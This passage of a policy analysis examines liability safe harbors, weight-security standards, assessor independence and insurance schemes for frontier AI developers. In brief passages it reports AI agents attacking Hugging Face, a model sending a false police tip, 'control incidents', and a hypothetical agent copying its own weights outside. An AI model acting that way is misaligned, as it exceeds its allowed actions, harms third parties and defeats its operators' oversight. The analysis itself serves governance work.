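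The defense had another flaw in cases of stolen weights, because it depended on whether the model had a certificate on the day of the injury, which could be long after the theft. For example, hackers might copy a model's weights in January because the developer's security is poor, then use the model to attack a hospital in June. If the developer improved its security and got a certificate in March, it would have a defense under the bill's wording. A developer whose weights were stolen in January despite excellent security would have no defense in June if it had retired the model in the spring and let its certificate lapse.

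Trial lawyers and industry groups opposed the bill. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that a company can already tell a court that it met a good standard, and that victims should not lose their rights if the standard turns out to be poor. The state Chamber of Commerce objected to vague terms such as "heightened care" and to the exclusion of industry from the private bodies.

McNerney gave up the legal protection in two steps. In April 2025 he agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. A victim could overcome the presumption with evidence that the court found contrary to it. But a victim who sues for negligence must produce evidence of carelessness anyway, so the presumption would have given developers very little. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the next version dropped the presumption too. TechNet,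 a technology trade group, then complained that the program "lacks clear incentives," according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026).

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text, which gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for approving third-party assessors. The criteria cover the assessors' expertise and independence, not developers' security. Developers don't have to hire an assessor. Those that do can pay market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that follows one of the program's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which is roughly how negligence law already treats compliance with a standard.

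Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the final bill, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed it. The law will therefore show whether developers volunteer for outside assessments without a safe harbor. As with the White House accord, though, joining would require little of them compared with strong security.

### The harms that SB 3444 covers

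Illinois's SB 3444 offered developers the strongest protection from liability for the worst outcomes. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February. It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing. A developer that meets the bill's conditions "shall not be held liable for critical harms."

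A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model causes or "materially enables." The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

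CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study, shows that other American bills on frontier AI use similar thresholds to identify the disasters that developers must work to prevent. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would impose strict liability at almost the same level. SB 3444 instead uses the threshold to decide when liability stops. If a terrorist made a weapon with a model's help, the victims' families could sue the developer for negligence if the weapon killed 99 people, but not if it killed 100.

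Under this threshold, a developer sued over an attack that killed 80 people and injured many more would have a reason to argue that at least 20 of the injuries were serious, while the victims would have to play them down. The bill does not define a serious injury. The developer could also owe $900 million for an accident that caused $900 million of damage but nothing for one that caused $2 billion, so fear of lawsuits would give it more reason to prevent the smaller accident.

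The bill has no exception for stolen models. In the earlier example, a criminal group used stolen weights to attack a power grid. If people directed the model throughout, the blackout would not be a critical harm and the developer could still be liable. If the group gave the model a target and left it to work alone, the developer could be immune. The bill would therefore give the most protection to developers of models that can carry out attacks on their own, which are the most dangerous models to have stolen.

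### Careless developers would keep their protection

A developer loses the immunity if it "intentionally or recklessly" caused the harm. Recklessness generally means consciously disregarding a serious risk. A developer that was merely negligent, for example by forgetting to close a former employee's account, would keep the immunity. Negligence is the only tort that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, so the bill would remove most of their exposure to lawsuits over these catastrophes.

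After a theft by a foreign government, it would be hard to decide whether the developer had been careless or reckless. Victims could cite a warning like Anthropic's about nation-state attackers and argue that the developer knew the danger and went ahead. The developer could reply that it had described its security honestly, as the bill called for. If the victims won that argument, other developers would write less candid reports.

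### Whether a weak protocol would qualify

To earn the immunity, a developer must publish a safety and security protocol with a "high-level summary" of seven subjects. These include how it tests for dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the risks, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering. When it releases a model, it must also publish a report on the model's test results. The bill sets no minimum level of security, and no official approves the protocol.

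A weak protocol would probably qualify a developer for immunity, as long as the developer followed it. Suppose a developer's protocol says that it keeps its model weights on password-protected servers and reviews the list of people with access once a year. If it does both, it has described its security and adhered to its protocol. Suppose another developer promises to remove departing employees' access within a day, but in one case takes three. Victims of an attack could argue that it lost its immunity by breaking its protocol, even if the delay had nothing to do with the attack. Developers could therefore limit their legal risk by promising as little as possible in the vaguest terms.

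A court could reject an empty document, because the bill requires the protocol to cover how the developer will "manage, assess, and mitigate" the risk of critical harm. It could also treat extremely poor security as reckless. These arguments would rule out the worst cases, but a developer with a mediocre protocol would still be protected. Ohio's data breach law at least requires a company to conform to a framework that someone else wrote.

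Several other provisions make the conditions easier to meet:

- The developer must follow its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so it could apparently relax its security the day after.
- It can redact whatever is necessary to protect security, trade secrets or proprietary information, without explaining why. The public might never see the part about model weights.
- It needs no new documents for a model if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference from one that it has already evaluated.
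- A developer that complies with a similar law in another state counts as complying in Illinois.

The last of these means some developers would not need to do anything new. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). A developer could use the same framework to claim immunity in Illinois.

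A developer with a similar protocol could also satisfy the conditions by accepting the European Union's safety and security requirements for AI models, or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. The European rules would hold the developer to a standard it does not write alone. However, it could instead choose the federal agreement, which requires access for testing but does not require the model to pass. CSIS reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has testing agreements with five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

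Immunity on these terms could make security worse. With a 20 percent chance of liability, the developer in the earlier example meets a good security standard even without a safe harbor. If SB 3444 protected the developer regardless of its security, it could return to basic security. That would save it $40 million a year but raise the expected harm from theft by $300 million.

### Support, opposition and a different Illinois law

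Until it supported SB 3444, OpenAI had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills, according to PPC Land. It gave its fullest account of the laws it wants in a June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces with comments. In the blueprint, OpenAI argues that Congress should turn the states' similar rules into a single national framework, which would give companies "regulatory certainty." SB 3444 fits that aim because it accepts European and federal arrangements in place of its own requirements and would stop applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

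Critics objected that the bill required too little of developers. Experts told Fortune (2026) that it was weak on corporate liability for a catastrophe and unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety plans and made them liable when their models seriously harmed children.

OpenAI's blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors" for severe harms, which appears to conflict with the company's position in Illinois. OpenAI could answer that SB 3444 is not a blanket safe harbor because it excludes reckless conduct. Khan calls the blueprint's phrase "a stance rather than a standard." The phrase doesn't specify how much care a developer owes, who can sue, or whether compliance would be a defense or only evidence of care.

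SB 3444 was still in a state senate committee in April 2026, and there is no sign that it passed. In July, Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Auditors will check whether a developer has complied with the law, including its duty to follow a published framework that covers cybersecurity. The developer writes that framework, so it could pass the audit even if the framework requires little.

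### Federal drafts in 2026

No federal draft published in 2026 appears to contain a liability shield like the one in SB 3444. The closest in structure is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. Under the draft, licensed assessors would check large developers twice a year, including whether their safety frameworks are adequate. The California Assembly committee's detailed description of the draft mentions no protection from lawsuits in return for these checks.

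Senate negotiators have discussed a different bill. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September.

The wording of the override could matter more to developers than any safe harbor. If it preempted state negligence claims and gave victims no federal right to sue, every developer would be immune from those claims without joining a voluntary program. If it preempted only AI statutes, victims could still sue for negligence and cite a breach of the federal duty as evidence.

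### The case against rewarding compliance

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, opposes all these forms of protection. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that complying with federal rules should create no immunity, safe harbor or presumption against liability under state law. The group says the three leading developers have each retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years. It concludes that companies cannot be left to write their own rules and that a government agency must set mandatory standards.

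ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that government examiners test models, inspect developers' practices and judge whether each safety framework is good enough. Private assessors could help later, and ARI would consider giving them limited protection from liability while the government was examining the same risks. Once the public relied mainly on private assessors, the assessors would be liable for their own negligence. Developers would get no protection at either stage.

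ARI can refuse developers legal relief because its plan does not depend on them volunteering. A coalition that fought SB 813 reasoned the same way, preferring that lawmakers regulate AI like other dangerous products. This approach works well if a legislature is willing to pass such a law. Otherwise, keeping liability intact preserves victims' rights but adds no security standard. Even ARI's plan would need an addition to protect model weights, because theft is not among the five risks that its mandatory standards would initially cover.

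Supporters of safe harbors reply that legal certainty can achieve more than the threat of a lawsuit. The academics and civil society experts who backed SB 813 wanted flexible standards combined with "legal and regulatory clarity." Their case is strongest for stolen weights, because lawsuits over such thefts would be rare, slow and hard to win. If victims have only a 7.5 percent chance of winning, as in the earlier example, they lose little by giving up their claims, and yearly inspections by an assessor could do much more to prevent the theft.

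But relief that costs victims little is also worth little to the developer, so it will not persuade the developer to meet an expensive standard. The argument also assumes that there is a standard. The RISE Act and SB 3444 would make a developer's liability more certain without giving the public any certainty about its security.

The Consumer Attorneys of California would keep the standard and drop the immunity, letting a court decide how much compliance should count. California took roughly this approach in the final SB 813. A developer could fairly object that it might spend $40 million a year on security and still lose in court, which is a reason not to volunteer. Illinois avoided this problem by making audits mandatory. OpenAI and Anthropic supported that law even though it gave them no immunity, so developers will accept some outside checks without it, at least when the developers write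 the framework that the auditors use.

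## What a security safe harbor for AI developers would need

An AI developer could apply for SAFETY Act approval today and cite good precedents for parts of its application. But the Act's protection depends on a finding of terrorism, so it might not cover the developer's liability after a theft by a foreign intelligence service.

### A developer's own security as an approved technology

The closest precedent comes from an electric utility. In October 2018, Hunton Andrews Kurth (2018) announced that it had helped an energy company obtain the first public certification of a company-wide internal cybersecurity program. Southern Company says its own program was certified that year, and the Department of Homeland Security lists an approval for that program from June 2024 to June 2029.

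The regulations, however, define a seller as a company that "sells or otherwise provides" an approved technology to customers, and a developer that protects only itself has no obvious customer. The department evidently did not treat this as an obstacle for Southern Company, but a victim's lawyer could still raise it in court.

The technology must also have the "specific purpose" of preventing terrorism or limiting its harm. Two lawyers quoted in Venable's *Inside Cybersecurity Quotes Dismas Locaria* (2014) thought similar wording in a bill would exclude general industrial software. A developer protects its weights mainly from competitors, criminals and spies, so it would need to show that it designed the program to guard against terrorists too.

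The department can approve standards as well as companies. It certified the American Petroleum Institute's standard for managing cyber risk in oil and gas pipelines, according to National Law Review's *SAFETY Act Series, Part 1* (2024). An organization that wrote a standard for protecting model weights could also apply for certification.

### Whether stealing weights is terrorism

Stealing a developer's model weights is unlawful and causes financial harm in the United States, which satisfies two parts of the Act's definition of terrorism. The third part is harder to satisfy because the thief's method must be meant to cause mass destruction, injury "or other loss." A spy who wants a copy of a model does not intend mass destruction. The developer does lose something valuable, but counting that as "other loss" would make most commercial hacking terrorism under the Act.

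The statute lets the Secretary of Homeland Security define the requirements further, and courts give weight to such express permission. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), however, judges decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, so they could reject a definition that stretched "terrorism" too far. The Secretary would also have diplomatic reasons not to call another government's espionage terrorism. And people outside the company would have little basis to sue over a theft that has not yet hurt them.

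A later attack using the stolen model fits the definition better. If a group used the model to black out a city, the Secretary could readily find that the group intended mass loss. But the Act covers claims only when the approved technology was "deployed in defense against" the attack, or in response to it or recovery from it. The developer's program protected its own servers, perhaps a year before the attack, and not the power grid. The developer would argue that keeping a dangerous model away from attackers is a defense against attacks that use it. No court appears to have considered the point.

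Some harm would fall outside the definition. A thief might lose control of the copied model, which could then damage hospital networks without anyone intending it. An attack might also hurt only people abroad, who could still try to sue the developer in an American court.

At a 2015 hearing on using the SAFETY Act for cybersecurity, subcommittee chairman John Ratcliffe noted that only terrorism triggers the Act, although it is extremely difficult to tell who is behind a cyberattack (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Promoting and Incentivizing Cybersecurity Best Practices*, 2016). The House had already voted to add a "qualifying cyber incident" as a second trigger, according to Pillsbury's *House of Representatives Passes SAFETY Act Amendment*. Senator Steve Daines proposed a similar change in the *Cyber SAFETY Act of 2018*. Neither proposal became law.

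Industry groups wanted the new trigger to cover attacks by "terrorists, nation states, and criminal organizations" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2019). They accepted that common cyberattacks should not count, but the Chamber's coalition objected to a threshold so high that approved companies could never use their protection. A high liability cap makes that dispute less important. A $9 billion cap does not reduce what a company owes if its liability is $20 million, so the law would not need a separate test of the attack's severity.

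### Judging security against a foreign intelligence service

Inspectors can test a scanner by sending fake weapons through it. A developer's security is harder to test, because a year without a detected theft may only mean that a theft went unnoticed. The department can consult other agencies and use classified studies, so it could ask the National Security Agency to try to break in. A successful break-in would show the developer what to fix, but another government might still know a way in even if the agency failed.

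Certification is also weak here because reviewers judge a technology against the seller's own specifications. A developer could specify a program that keeps out criminal groups, pass the review, and then rely on the liability protection after a theft by a foreign government, which the program was never meant to stop. The department could prevent this by writing the required performance into the approval, as its regulations allow.

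At the 2015 hearing, Representative James Langevin doubted that anyone could say the best security products of the day would still work in five years, the shortest normal term for a SAFETY Act approval. He also recalled the theft of customer data from the retailer Target, where security software had detected the malware but the alert got lost among many others. A review of the product alone would have missed that failure, so an assessor also has to watch how a developer's staff use their tools.

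The department could fix some of these problems itself.

| Problem | Can the department fix it without Congress? |
|---|---|
| Unclear whether a company can be the "seller" of security it uses only for itself | Probably, by changing its regulations |
| No approved standard for protecting model weights | Yes, by adopting one or issuing a block designation |
| Approvals last at least five years | Yes, because the regulations set the term |
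| Reviewers may lack the skills to test defenses against foreign spies | Partly, by using other agencies' experts |
| Espionage may not count as terrorism | Doubtful, since courts could reject a broad definition |
| Unintended harm and harm only abroad are not covered | No |
| The cap cannot exceed the insurance reasonably available | No |
| Gross negligence does not forfeit the cap | No |

Congress would have to rewrite the SAFETY Act's trigger, cap and exclusions, so it might as well pass a separate law for AI developers. That law could still borrow the Act's system of advance approval.

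### Choosing a security level

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, is the obvious starting point for the standard. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees, and defines five security levels, each based on the attackers it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate effort behind the attack |
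|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading intelligence services in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable services in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

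Later standards cover parts of this scale. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for developers to set a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is close to level 3. In August 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed adapting its main catalog of security measures to AI, including a version for developers. The 2026 standard by Thiergart and colleagues covers level 5. CSIS found that nearly all the state and international frameworks it examined require developers to protect model weights or similar systems.

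Federal agencies added guidance on incidents in October 2026. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes voluntary practices that include keeping tamper-resistant logs, preserving evidence and finding the root cause of a failure. These practices apply to the training and evaluation of AI agents and do not set a level of protection for weights. But good logs would help a court decide how a thief got in and whether the developer was following the standard at the time. No official American standard appears to give assessors a pass-or-fail test for level 4.

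A safe harbor that required level 3 security would improve security little, because OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below that level already. Requiring level 5 would improve security the most, but no developer could qualify soon. Level 4 is a more useful target, provided developers get some liability relief while working toward it. Congress could copy the SAFETY Act's temporary approvals for prototypes and give a developer limited relief for up to three years while it builds level 4 security. The relief would end if the developer missed a scheduled milestone.

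### Who should choose and pay the assessor

An assessor that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a test of a remedy for this in Gujarat, an Indian state where polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

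Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories they audited also cut pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts.

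This is strong evidence that changing how assessors are chosen and paid can affect both their reports and the behavior of the companies they inspect. But the experiment changed several rules together, so it could not fully separate the effects of random assignment, the central fund and the repeat checks. The Gujarat regulator could also punish factories that failed. A voluntary program can only withhold its benefits, so a developer facing an honest but unfavorable report might leave.

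Security is harder to measure than smoke, but a program could use the same rules. Developers would pay into a fund, the government would choose the assessor, and a second team would repeat some tests, such as trying to copy decoy model weights. With so few developers, there might be only two or three qualified firms to choose from at random. Khan suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry.

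Another option is to involve insurers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars and is funded by car insurers, who want accurate ratings because they pay for crashes. An insurer that covered a developer would have a similar reason to want an honest security report, provided its potential losses were large enough. As a further check, *The FRONTIER Act*, a House bill from July, would have the Government Accountability Office report each year on whether auditors remain independent of the AI industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

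### Theft or any harm the model does

The harm that triggers relief should match what the assessor checks. If the assessor examines only how a developer guards its model weights, relief should cover only harm that follows from theft of those weights. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) cites investigations showing that stronger monitoring and better isolation of the test environment could have prevented or limited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. A company could protect its weights very well and still lack both, so a broader trigger would give it relief for failures in safeguards that nobody had inspected.

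A safe harbor could draw the line using the October federal guidance, which distinguishes cybersecurity incidents from "control incidents." Hoefer explains that in a cybersecurity incident, someone attacks a computer system or its data, while in a control incident, the AI system itself takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's controls. A narrow safe harbor would cover cybersecurity incidents that target model weights and leave control incidents to ordinary law.

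The two kinds can overlap. For example, an agent might copy its own weights to an outside server, where a criminal finds them. The law should specify whether that counts as theft. Covering the case would be reasonable if the security standard required defenses against the developer's own models. Otherwise, a developer would get relief for a danger it never had to address.

The law also has to define when a theft has happened. California's definition of a critical safety incident, which Counsel Stack reproduces, includes access to weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts unauthorized access even if nobody has been hurt. This broader definition suits a safe harbor better, because an official could examine the theft while the evidence was fresh and tell the developer whether the safe harbor applied. Under California's definition, that decision might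 have to wait years, until someone was hurt.

A deadline for reporting thefts would give that official a better chance of finding the evidence. If the deadline ran only from the day the developer noticed the theft, the developer would face no penalty for slow monitoring. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company did not detect the tip until late September and told the police in early October. A standard could therefore require monitoring that would normally detect a large transfer of weights within a day, and a developer without such monitoring would lose its liability relief.

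### What insurers could cover

A liability cap tied to insurance, like the SAFETY Act's, would depend on how much coverage developers could buy. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had coverage of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. If the policy covered theft and its $300 million limit set the cap, victims of an attack that caused $50 billion in losses would recover at most 0.6 cents per dollar lost.

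Insurers may offer even less in future. Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) reports that some are starting to exclude AI risks from their policies, though specialist insurers and start-ups see an opportunity to cover them. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that ordinary insurance is unlikely to handle extreme risks and proposes catastrophe bonds instead. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens, so they would want evidence of AI developers' good security before buying.

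*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of coverage. Developers would have to buy private insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses, and the federal government would cover the largest ones. This could pay victims much more, but if the government charged too little for its coverage, taxpayers would subsidize the developers' risk.

### A mutual insurer owned by developers

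*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, Lawfare, September 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI developers. A mutual insurer is owned by the companies it insures, so the members' own money pays the claims. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. The paper criticizes existing liability law because courts are slow and lawyers settle most cases without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

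*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an earlier piece by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, cites a fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. According to the piece, the insurer spread methods of preventing fires and encouraged people to build with brick. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain business if developers bought more insurance.

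Suppose six developers each put $500 million into a mutual insurer and promise another $1 billion if there is a large loss. Together they could pay $9 billion, about 30 times the coverage OpenAI reportedly had. Each member could lose $1.5 billion because of another member's bad security, so it would want the mutual to inspect every member and expel those with the worst practices. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) similarly argues that shared liability would give competing developers a reason to monitor one another and cooperate on safety. It notes that many large American law firms, which also compete fiercely, insure themselves through mutuals.

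AI developers might find a mutual insurer harder to run than law firms do. Its inspectors would learn the secrets of competing developers, so they would have to work for the mutual and not for its members. Members might also agree on a lax security standard, or set fees that kept out a smaller competitor. And a single flaw in a chip or cloud service that all the members use could let a thief steal from several of them at once, when the mutual had only enough money to cover one major loss.

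Developers would also need a reason to buy coverage from the mutual. A developer that expects to win most lawsuits over stolen weights has little liability to insure. Either courts would have to hold developers liable more often, or Congress would have to require them to carry the coverage. If Congress did so, it would also have to stop a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer it alone owned, since no outsider would then lose money if the developer's security failed.

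The mutual has a clear advantage over a safe harbor because victims keep all their rights. A developer would still owe whatever the mutual could not pay. But that leaves nothing to attract a reluctant developer. Congress could combine the two ideas by offering only the mutual's members a liability cap equal to what the mutual can pay.

### The same theft under two designs

A narrow safe harbor and a broad one would divide the cost of a theft differently. The narrow design applies that $9 billion cap only to claims over a stolen model. To qualify, a developer must meet a security standard, and an assessor chosen by the government checks its compliance every year. A developer loses the cap if it is grossly negligent or hides a theft. The broad design gives a developer immunity for any catastrophe its model causes, on terms like those of Illinois's SB 3444.

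Suppose criminals steal a model from a developer that had met the standard and followed its published plan. They use the model to cause $50 billion of damage, and a court would find the developer negligent despite its compliance. The developer has enough money to pay in full.

| Who bears the loss | No safe harbor | Narrow cap | Broad immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | $50 billion | $1.5 billion, through the mutual | Nothing |
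| The other five members | Nothing | $7.5 billion | Nothing |
| Victims and their own insurers | Nothing | $41 billion | $50 billion |

Suppose the developer had ignored a warning about the flaw for six months. Under the narrow design, a court could find gross negligence and remove the cap, leaving the developer liable for the full $50 billion. Under the broad design, the developer would still owe nothing unless the victims proved that it was reckless or had breached its own plan. If the developer's own agents had caused the damage without any theft, the broad immunity could apply but the narrow cap would not apply.

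The narrow design must still attract members. In the earlier example, a developer with a 10 percent chance of being held liable would pay $50 million a year outside the program. It would join because joining would cost less, at $43.6 million, including $40 million for security. If level 4 cost $90 million a year and reduced the chance of theft to 0.2 percent, the developer would join only if its chance of being held liable were above about 27 percent. To attract a developer with a 10 percent chance, the government would have to add another inducement, such as a preference in federal contracts.

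A cap also does nothing for victims who cannot prove negligence, and they probably couldn't if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights. The mutual could instead pay victims a fixed amount, without proof of negligence, whenever investigators traced an attack to a member's stolen weights. With the $40 million standard and a 10 percent chance of liability, the developer would still save money by joining if that guaranteed payment were below $2.5 billion. Victims would get up to 5 cents per dollar of losses.

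Without a program, the developer in this example causes an average of $500 million of harm a year and pays for $50 million of it, leaving others to bear $450 million. The guaranteed payment would reduce the amount others bear to about $190 million, almost entirely because there would be fewer thefts. Broad immunity would raise it to $500 million if the developer kept its basic security.
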